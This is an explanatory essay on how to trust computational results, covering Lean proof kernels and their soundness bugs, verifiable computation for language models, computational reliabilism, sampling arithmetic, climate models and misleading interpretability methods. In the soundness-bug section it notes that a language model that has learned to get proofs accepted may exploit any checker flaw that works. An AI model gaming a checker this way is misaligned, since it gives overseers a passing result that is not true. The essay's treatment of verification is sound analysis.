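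The complete proof fills almost 200 terabytes, and compression only reduced it to 14 terabytes. Heule and colleagues therefore published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it in another 16,000. The total is not much less than the original 35,000 hours, so the reader mainly gains a simpler program to trust.

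*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that itself has a formal proof of correctness, which further reduces what a reader must take on trust. In a test of the checker, another solver generated the proof again, which took 508 processor days. The proof filled 389 terabytes in a more detailed format, and checking the cases took 2,608 processor days, about five times as long as solving them. But the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

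The checker can only confirm that the logical conditions have no solution. Someone still has to confirm that those conditions express the question about triples. Heule and colleagues generated the conditions with 19 lines of C code, which a programmer can read in a few minutes.

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) concludes that the proof's correctness is beyond question because Heule and colleagues formally verified all of it, including their search method. That overstates what they did in 2016. They checked the solver's output and did not need to prove the solver correct, because the checker would reject a faulty solver's proof.

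Heule and colleagues say that, to a person, such a proof is "a giant heap of random information". They did find what looks like a reason the split fails at 7,825. If 2,520 is in the first group, every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in the first group and 625 and 7,800 in the second. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't go in either group. Anyone can check these sums on a calculator, but it is still unclear why those four numbers must be in those groups.

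### What a proof assistant checks

SAT proofs deal only with true-or-false variables. Proof assistants apply the same approach to mathematics in general, using a simple program to check what a complicated one has written. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

Its user begins with a formal statement. "The sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "for all natural numbers a and b, if Even(a) and Even(b), then Even(a + b)." The library must define every word in the statement. Here Even(a) means there is a number r with a = r + r.

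A proof in Lean is an object that the kernel, a small part of the program, can inspect. Tan (2026) explains in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* that Lean treats each statement as a type, and that proving the statement means constructing an object of that type. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the object is a procedure that takes a number r with a = r + r and a number s with b = s + s. It returns r + s with a proof that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). The kernel applies fixed rules to confirm that the procedure has the required type.

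People usually build these objects with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", rather than writing them by hand. Tactics can be long and full of bugs, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes that this is harmless because the kernel rejects any invalid proof, whatever produced it. For the same reason, a language model can write the proof.

The kernel also has to accept some axioms without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets equivalent objects count as the same object. A user can have Lean list the axioms behind any theorem. If the author left a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", the list shows it as an additional axiom.

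Some proofs require the reader to trust more than the kernel. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper on finite fields, uses 25 checking programs that run outside the kernel for its large computations. The reader must trust the kernel, Lean's compiler, two published results that the formal proof takes as axioms, and the main statement, which rests on four short definitions. The reader doesn't have to trust the project's Python programs or data.

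The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four checks, each stronger than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem, and its own proof has no open gap | The imported libraries, their axioms and the meaning of the statement |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the theorem's foundations | The honesty of the libraries' authors and the meaning of the statement |
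| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that entered the library without passing the kernel | The kernel, the meaning of the statement and the absence of a skilled attacker |
| comparator, with a second kernel | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with the reader's own copy of the statement | Lean's logic, the isolation, comparator itself, the absence of a fault that affects both kernels, and the reader's copy |

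Checking a formal proof takes much less time than writing one. The Indian Express reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By contrast, Lean's official kernel can check mathlib, the main Lean library of mathematics, in about 34 minutes of processor time. The fastest alternative at the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests proof-checking programs, needs about one minute.

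### When the kernel accepts a falsehood

A soundness bug is a kernel fault that lets a false statement pass. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) tests for one by whether the fault lets someone construct an accepted proof of the statement False. Any statement follows from False, so one such proof would make every statement provable.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Kumar's file had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it. But the file exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit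 to a short proof of False. The developers pushed a fix one hour after his report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Nanoda did not have the same bug, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean (2026) gives the usual argument for having several kernels, that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. This works well against accidents, because two separately written programs seldom fail on the same line of a proof written in good faith. A second kernel adds less protection against someone looking for faults, who can find one in each program and use both in the same file.

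AI systems have become good at finding soundness bugs. A week before the Collatz fix, the developers had repaired another one, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) says that exploiting this bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. In September the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) listed three more ways to prove False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs. Another overflowed a 32-bit counter and needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

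A false theorem can get check marks even when the kernel's rules are sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with blue check marks beside it. The proof exploited a fault in the function Lean uses to extract pieces of text.

All three September bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, so nobody is likely to hit one by accident while writing an ordinary proof. But a language model that has learned to get files accepted may use any input that works. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as hostile ones and recommends checking them using comparator with a second kernel.

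Results at the Lean Kernel Arena show how difficult it is to write a correct kernel. In late November 2026 the site was testing 36 kernels on 97 invalid proofs, and nine kernels accepted at least one. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. That is good evidence that these two can catch the tricks used in these proofs, which include only tricks that somebody has thought of.

### The statement may not mean what it seems to

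Even a perfect kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This is the most serious weakness of formal proofs because machine checking cannot remove it.

Some surprises come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every division an answer by setting x/0 = 0, and it also sets log 0 = 0 and log(−x) = log x, as Tan explains. Suppose a haulage firm proves in Lean that distance divided by time is at most 100 km/h for every trip in its records. A trip of 500 km in zero hours would satisfy the theorem, because Lean treats its speed as 0.

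Tan had to deal with this in his own work. The conjecture he studied concerns the "quality" of a list of whole numbers, which is one logarithm divided by another. The ordinary formula has no value for some lists, but Lean still supplies one. This doesn't affect the result, because the formula has a value for every list in the disproof, but a reader has to check that.

A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because no such primes exist. If two conditions in a long formal statement contradict each other, the theorem holds whatever it claims, and the contradiction may be hard to notice because the conditions can be several files apart.

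The remedy is to read the statement and every definition it uses. A tool called Comparator makes this manageable. The reader writes a short file that states the theorem without a proof and, in the settings Lean describes for the tool, lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. For a file of millions of lines, such as Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person then has to judge only a short statement and the library definitions it relies on.

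Good definitions help too. Tan wrote his so that a person would have no doubt that they matched the paper's, and in doing so he found many errors and omissions in the original written proof. He complains that most projects written by language models care only that the target theorem is true. Their definitions are non-standard and their code is disorganised, which makes it harder to read the one part that no kernel can check. (A written proof may also differ from its formal version, as critics say of OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, even when the theorem is the same.)

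### Proving that a program ran

A company that sells answers from a large language model could save money by secretly running a smaller one. The answers might still be good, so checking them would not reveal the switch. The customer needs a proof that the stated program ran on the stated inputs, and usually has neither the hardware nor the data to run it again.

In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks random questions of the powerful machine that did the work. For example, a program might start with 1 and double it a million times, wrapping around at a large prime. The record has about a million rows, and each row after the first must be double the one before. If only one row breaks this rule, a checker who looks at ten rows at random will almost certainly miss it.

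So the machine turns the record into a polynomial f, whose values at an agreed list of points are the rows. It publishes a short fingerprint of f, made with a cryptographic hash function, so that it can't switch polynomials later. The doubling rule becomes an equation between two polynomials, which are identical if every row is right and different if even one row is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the checker picks a random point from a quintillion (10¹⁸), the check misses a wrong row at most once in a trillion times.

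This resembles Freivalds's test, since one error anywhere in the record makes the two sides disagree almost everywhere. The order matters in the same way, because the machine must commit to its record before the checker reveals where it will look. The checker needs further tests to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to a polynomial of low enough degree.

The machine can do all this without a live questioner if it takes its "random" points from a hash of its own fingerprint. In practice, it cannot control which points the hash gives. This produces a single file, called a succinct proof, that anyone can check later in far less time than the original run took.

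The reader has to trust the hash function and the equations that describe the program's steps. If the equations omitted one rule of the processor, a machine could break that rule and still produce a valid proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* addresses this with a Lean proof that one widely used kind of encoding is sound for the S-two system. But no proof of this kind shows that the program was the right one to run, so the tax program would pass even if it used last year's rates.

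For neural networks, the main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. The run itself takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. The best-known figure for a larger model comes from *zkLLM* (2024), in which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to make a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. That proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Many current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so a proof for every answer is still far from practical. These systems also replace the network's decimal numbers with whole numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly rounded version of the model.

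### Must a person be able to survey a proof?

Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so there is no such map. The computer's part took over a thousand hours, and nobody could go through it by hand.

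In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can look it over and check all of it. Part of the four-colour proof can't be checked this way, and mathematicians rely instead on a report of what a computer did. We believe the report because experience has shown that the hardware and the program are reliable. Tymoczko concluded that if we accept the theorem as proved, some of mathematics rests on something like an experiment.

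Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who at first gives proofs the others can follow. Later he just announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence for trusting computers.

Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that even a short proof on paper depends on eyesight and memory, but we don't usually say that this makes the theorem empirical. He thinks eyesight and memory give us access to the reasoning but are not part of what justifies the conclusion. He extends this to other people and to computers. He argues that we are entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, unless we have a reason to doubt it,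 because intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. Someone who learns a theorem from a computer can therefore know it without first collecting evidence that the computer is reliable.

Tymoczko and Burge disagree about whether the machine's reliability is part of the evidence for the theorem or only a background condition. Burge is persuasive about ordinary cases, since nobody tests a calculator before trusting it with a multiplication. But the entitlement to trust that he describes lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and now there often is. Language models produce intelligible messages whether or not the messages are true, and in 2026 two kernels accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A careful reader then asks empirical questions of the kind Tymoczko had in mind, such as which version of the kernel ran and how it did on known bad proofs.

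In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. It covers both the part Appel and Haken had argued on paper and the part they had left to the computer. Readers no longer need to trust programs written for this one theorem, only Coq's general kernel, which many people use and test. A person can survey the theorem's statement and, with more effort, the kernel, although the proof itself is no easier to survey than before.

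Whether the kernel ran correctly on a given machine is still a matter of observation, as Tymoczko could say, but human checking also rests on observation, and for long proofs it can be less reliable than machine checking. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues point out in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that what mathematicians accept as a proof in practice differs strikingly from the theoretical definition. Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture included hundreds of pages of argument as well as computer calculations, and the referees spent years on it without being able to certify the whole.

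## Judging a result that comes with no proof

In 2000, Jonathan Gregory and Jason Lowe used HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, to project that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. No proof assistant can confirm this projection, because the model's equations only approximate the real ocean, even if the program solves them perfectly. Weather forecasts and the predictions of trained models have the same limitation. A reader who can't check such a result directly has to judge the method that produced it.

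### Trusting a reliable method

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose a theory for judging results that come with no proof, which they call computational reliabilism. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Here the process is a computer simulation, and nobody needs to follow its steps. Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable and today's cup wasn't just luck.

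Goldman did not require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want them to have reasons for trusting both the process and the checks on it. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random layout of households. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are suspect, so that program needs checking too. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

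"Grounds for Trust: Essential Epistemic Opacity and Computational Reliabilism" lists four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. It does not measure how much each should count.

### What each kind of evidence requires

Verifying a simulation means checking that the program solves the model's equations correctly. Testers run it on problems whose solutions they already know. They can also make the simulation's steps smaller and see whether the error shrinks as fast as theory predicts. With many common methods, halving the step should cut the error to a quarter, so an error that only halves suggests a mistake in the code. Each run also needs checking, because a correct program can still read the wrong input file.

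People validate a simulation by comparing its results with measurements. They have to estimate how much the two disagree, judge whether the disagreement is small enough for the intended use, and justify extending the comparison to the conditions of that use. The last step is often the hardest, because people tend to want simulations for conditions that nobody has measured.

Beisbart objects that validation does little about opacity as Durán and Formanek define it. Their definition concerns whether anyone can check that the results follow from the model, while validation tests whether the model fits the world. He is right that validation can't replace that check, because a program that solves its equations wrongly may still match the measurements if a second mistake cancels the first.

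To show that a result is robust, researchers need several models with different structures that give the same result, not just one model run with different settings. They then look for the shared feature that produces the result. Durán and Formanek give the example of a 2010 study in which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One tracked individuals, and the other tracked whole local populations and the travel between them. The epidemics peaked at almost the same time, although 5–10% more of the population was infected in the second simulation.

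The agreement between the two simulations is weaker evidence than Durán and Formanek suggest. They take it as good reason to believe that the core of both models matches the timing of the real epidemic. But both simulations used the same initial and boundary conditions, so their agreement could not expose a mistake in those conditions. Two simulations that agree may also both differ from a real outbreak.

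A track record has to include failures. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed. Such a track record helps a reader judge a new program only if someone has kept it and the new program resembles the old ones in the relevant ways.

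Specialists use expert knowledge to choose a model's assumptions and decide what range of results is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this knowledge weak evidence on its own, because one expert's view may be idiosyncratic. Relying on it can also be circular. If experts discard every result outside the range they expect, the remaining results will agree with them whether or not the experts are right.

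### Extending the theory to trained models

*Beyond transparency* applies computational reliabilism to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, the scientific knowledge that developers build into the system, and scrutiny by other people. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the theory as depending only on whether an algorithm tends to give trustworthy outputs, but Durán asks for more than good technical performance.

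Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. Durán misreads this score as about 95% correct answers. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

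Durán argues that this gives no reason to believe that anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network used no research on either. The difference it found might come from how the photos were taken or from whom the courts convict.

He does not reject every result that comes before an explanation. BenevolentAI's software, which links data on diseases, genes and drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for covid-19. Other scientists objected that it might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on its use. Further laboratory tests supported the suggestion. Those tests would have been just as informative about the drug if somebody had guessed it, so they support the result more directly than they support the software.

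Reliability also depends on the task. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a person as justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. In a case that Durán discusses, a model trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk score. The records did show a low risk for these patients, because hospitals gave them extra care. The model might be reliable for predicting what happens under existing care but dangerous for deciding who can go home.

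### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a fraction p of a large collection is faulty. One random draw is sound with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. If 1% or more of the collection were faulty, 299 draws would all be sound less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that such a sample excludes a fault rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. A sample of 298 would be slightly too small, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 5%.

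Suppose a hospital group trains a model on ten million records, and a doctor reads 299 of them, chosen at random, and finds no faults. The doctor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are faulty. The size of the archive hardly affects that calculation, but just under 1% of ten million is still almost 100,000 faulty records. The sample is also poor protection against sabotage. If someone had altered 250 records, the chance of drawing even one of them would be about 0.75%.

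The same arithmetic applies to past predictions. If a model has made 299 predictions, all correct, the reader can exclude an error rate of 1% or more, as long as the cases are like random, independent draws from the cases the reader cares about. For example, 299 correct forecasts of "no rain" in a desert are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be in Scotland. If the record contains one error, the reader needs 473 predictions to exclude the same rate. Excluding an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 predictions without an error.

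The supplier must not choose which record to show. If a firm tests 100 models that are each wrong 1% of the time, about five will get through 299 cases without an error, and the firm can advertise those five. A low overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the model always fails. If that group makes up 0.5% of patients, there is more than a one-in-five chance that a random sample of 299 patients will include none of them.

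*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) raises a related objection to computational reliabilism. A doctor may be more reliable than a model for the whole population and less reliable for people with a particular disease, or the other way round. If the theory tells people to defer to whichever is more reliable, they still have to decide which population to compare them on, and there may be no obvious choice.

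### When new cases are unlike the old

The calculation fails when the new cases come from a different population, because the average error on test data estimates the expected error on new data only if both come from the same distribution. Otherwise, even a very small test error does not guarantee a small error on new data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) states the same-distribution condition formally and argues that human intelligence and its environment never satisfy it. A model may still work well without the guarantee if the new cases have changed only a little.

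Hatherley describes several ways in which medical data change. A hospital may replace its records software, wealthier people may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more people to seek a test. A surge in testing can make positive results less reliable even if the model remains as accurate as before for people with the condition and for people without it. Suppose it is right for 90% of each group. If 40% of those tested have the condition, about six in seven positive results are correct. If the surge reduces that share to 5%, only about one in three is correct.

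Knowing something about the process helps people anticipate such changes. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses covid-19 from symptoms. As the virus mutates, some of those symptoms may become less common. Doctors can foresee the problem only if they know that the model uses those symptoms, or can connect what it has learned to what they know about the disease.

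Updating the model on recent data may help, but the old record applies only to the old version, so the count towards 299 has to start again after a substantial update. Hatherley points out that two patients with the same symptoms may get different diagnoses before and after an update, and that the newer one isn't necessarily better.

Duede argues that past success can't justify belief in a model's reliability, whether it is the success of deep learning in general or of that model on new data. This seems too strong when cases are drawn at random from a stable population, because the model's past success rate can then be used to estimate its future one. But the claim is right about most other uses, where we also need an argument that the new cases are similar enough to the past ones.

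### Rare errors and careless readers

Even a correct estimate of the error rate may leave out how serious the errors are. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers an objection by Humphreys that a single error can be serious enough to cancel a good record. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 was faster, and a number for its horizontal speed became too large for the 16 bits the program allowed for it.

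When a program makes a serious error, Durán proposes running it again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and people may still consider the program reliable. If it recurs, they should find out which piece of evidence was misleading and revise or limit their trust. For instance, they might trust a face recognition program only when nobody is wearing a mask.

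A memory fault that never recurs can still kill someone, so calling it bad luck doesn't settle whether to use the program. Trusting a program only under certain conditions works only if someone has thought of the conditions that matter. Durán describes a drug-monitoring system, NarxCare, that wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had considered that possibility when judging the system's reliability.

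Schmidt and Blatt note in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) that Durán and Formanek never say how often a method must be right to count as reliable. They argue that the required rate should rise with the stakes. An error rate just under 1% may be acceptable for film recommendations, but it would mean almost 100 mistakes in 10,000 radiation doses.

They also argue that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may take this as certain, while the robot's developer knows when to doubt it. Their own example is a police robot that maps radiation. The robot is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could enter a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the screen.

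Most users can't investigate such limits themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test the system and the training of its users. The certifiers would need a list of the main design choices and the problems the developers expect. Here Schmidt and Blatt draw on Alvarado, who argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) that people need some idea of where errors could come from. The need for such a list weakens the claim that one can judge a method entirely from outside, although the list is far less than a full account of the process.

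### Showing that nobody has changed the inputs

A doctor who samples ten million records needs to know that the model was trained on those same records. A hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, lets the supplier commit to a whole collection by publishing one short fingerprint.

Suppose there are four records, A, B, C and D. The supplier applies a cryptographic hash function to each to get four fingerprints. It joins the fingerprints of A and B and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, and then joins and hashes those two results to get a final fingerprint, called the root. To show that C is in the collection, the supplier provides C, the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The reader hashes C, joins and hashes the result with each of the other two fingerprints in turn, and checks that the final result equals the published root.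 In practice, nobody can find a different record that passes this check.

Each doubling of the collection adds only one fingerprint to this check. A collection of 2⁴⁰ records, about 1.1 trillion, needs 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. That is small enough for a reader to combine a hash tree with the sampling test. The supplier publishes the root, the reader picks 299 random positions, and the supplier has to produce those records with their fingerprints. The fingerprints total less than 400 kilobytes. As in an interactive proof, the supplier has to commit to the records before learning which ones the reader will check.

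The root shows that the records have not changed since the supplier published the root, but they may have been wrong from the start. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the tree preserves the wrong readings. The root also doesn't show that the computation used these records and no others, which would take a proof of the run itself.

Sometimes the data ought to change. Sailors used to measure sea temperature in buckets of water, which cooled before they read the thermometer, and climate scientists now correct for this. They can publish a new root for the corrected data and keep the old one, so anyone can compare the two versions and judge the correction.

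### Climate models as a test case

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates in short steps how heat, air and water move between them. In HadCM3, an atmospheric box at the equator measures about 280 by 420 kilometres. Clouds are much smaller, but they affect the temperature of the whole box, so the calculation is incomplete without them. Modellers therefore add formulas that estimate the average effect of clouds from conditions in the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considerations outside mathematics and physical theory may help determine the numbers in these formulas.

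Nobody can yet compare a climate projection for 2100 with measurements. Modellers can simulate the twentieth century, but they already know how it turned out and may have used that knowledge to adjust their models. The sampling calculation doesn't apply, because a future with far more carbon dioxide isn't a random draw from the past. Durán and Formanek say this is why climate science relies more on expert knowledge than on validation, though they call expert knowledge the weaker kind of evidence.

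The climate scientist Isaac Held wrote in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005) that as models include more processes, they may simulate the climate better while scientists find it harder to say why the models behave as they do. Held thinks we understand a complicated system by relating it to simpler ones. Biologists can study bacteria and fruit flies before mammals, but climate scientists have to build their simpler systems themselves. He wanted them to maintain a series of increasingly complex models to see what each added process does.

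HadCM3's modellers know its equations, but Beisbart notes that it is extremely difficult to infer how the figure of 0.44 metres would change if they used a different formula for clouds. They can run the model again to find out, but they would then have to explain the new figure too.

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) that scientists can't trace the errors of a large climate model to one part. The parts interact throughout a run, and modellers often adjust one to make up for faults in another. If the simulated clouds reflect five watts per square metre too much sunlight and the simulated ground reflects five watts too little, the total is still correct. Correcting only the clouds would make the total wrong, so the model would look worse even though one part had improved. Old choices also become hard to undo,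 because later parts were built around them.

Modellers can isolate some faults by running the atmosphere model alone with measured sea temperatures, or by replacing one cloud formula and comparing the results. But a part that works well alone may behave differently when connected to the rest. Lenhard and Winsberg therefore have a strong argument that modellers can't trace every error to its source, but a weaker one that they can't trace any.

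It also does not affect some large-scale results, because they do not depend on a large model. The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre to space, as much as an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C) would. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces this by about 3.7 watts, or 1.5%. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1.5%, or about 1 °C, to restore the balance.

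Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald included this in a model of a single column of air and got a warming of about 2 °C. Their model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, would cool. Balloons and satellites have since measured cooling there, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere. This is good evidence that carbon dioxide warms the surface, and of roughly how much it does so. It isn't good evidence for a rainfall projection for one valley, or for the second decimal place of 0.44.

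Agreement between many large models supports those finer results less than it would if the models were independent, because modelling centres copy code from each other, use similar formulas and compare their models with the same measurements. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011) that a set of 24 models was equivalent to about eight independent ones. If errors were independent, averaging 24 models would reduce the typical error to about a fifth of a single model's, and averaging eight would reduce it to about a third. Averaging would not reduce an error that all the models shared. The global models of that generation all used boxes too large to represent individual clouds, so they could all have been wrong about clouds in the same direction.

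## How simplified views of a computation mislead

Isaac Held wanted climate scientists to maintain simpler models because the large ones had become so hard to understand. Similarly, people who face an opaque computation often want an account of it, meaning a simplified description of how it produced its result. An account is faithful if it describes what the computation did, rather than another method that would give the same result. If a child works out 25 × 16 as 100 × 4, an account that describes long multiplication is unfaithful, even though every line of it is correct.

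Checking a computation's result won't expose a wrong account of how the computation reached it, because the result can still be right. The account can also contain real patterns or a valid proof and still mislead the reader about how the computation worked.

### Patterns that explain nothing

Usually nobody can check an account of a process against the truth, because nobody knows how the process works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a processor that engineers understand completely. They applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

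Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 switching transistors. They used this to build a simulator that tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three Atari games on it (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) for ten seconds each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working joystick.

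Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by looking at what an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Effect of jamming a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
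| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe some of the 186 as transistors for Donkey Kong, because each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and any program may use that circuit. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong subtracts one number from another before its first frame. Jamming a transistor that matters only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running, but it would also stop a fourth game or a tax program that subtracts.

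The table's 1,565 transistors with no effect are just as easy to mistake for unnecessary ones. A transistor that matters only when a player fires a shot can't affect the first frame, and jamming the same transistors "off" might have given a different list.

Other methods also found patterns. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. They suspected that these transistors were more active at some stages of the game than at others. The average activity of whole regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

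They also used a standard technique to summarise the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying signals. Some of the signals closely matched the chip's clock, and one matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but no one can work out how a computer adds just from knowing that it has a clock. Such a summary can be true at every moment and still not be enough to work out what comes next, like the view of rule 90 that records whether a pair contains any black. Jonas and Kording used six signals because six gave the most interpretable results. Choosing a setting for its readability will produce a readable picture whether or not the process is simple.

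Some of the findings were right. A test of whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects the results of arithmetic. But in the game Pitfall, the same test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Someone who didn't already know the design could not have told which of these findings to believe.

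Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, and they used a narrow set of experiments. They think they would have learned more by making the chip repeat a single operation while they jammed its transistors, or by starting from the theory that a computer needs an adder and searching for one. Their study shows that these methods can fail even with complete and perfectly accurate data, not that they always fail, so collecting more data is not enough. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, compares that field's position to the one Jonas and Kording described, with many striking observations but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

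The name of a part is suspect when it comes from the cases the analyst happened to test. "Donkey Kong transistor" is such a name, as running a fourth game would show. It also helps to ask whether anyone has tried the same method on a system people already understand.

### A written proof that Lean did not check

A computer-checked proof often comes with a paper for people to read. Lean checks only the formal file, though many readers assume it has also checked the argument in the paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how much that argument can differ from the one in the formal file.

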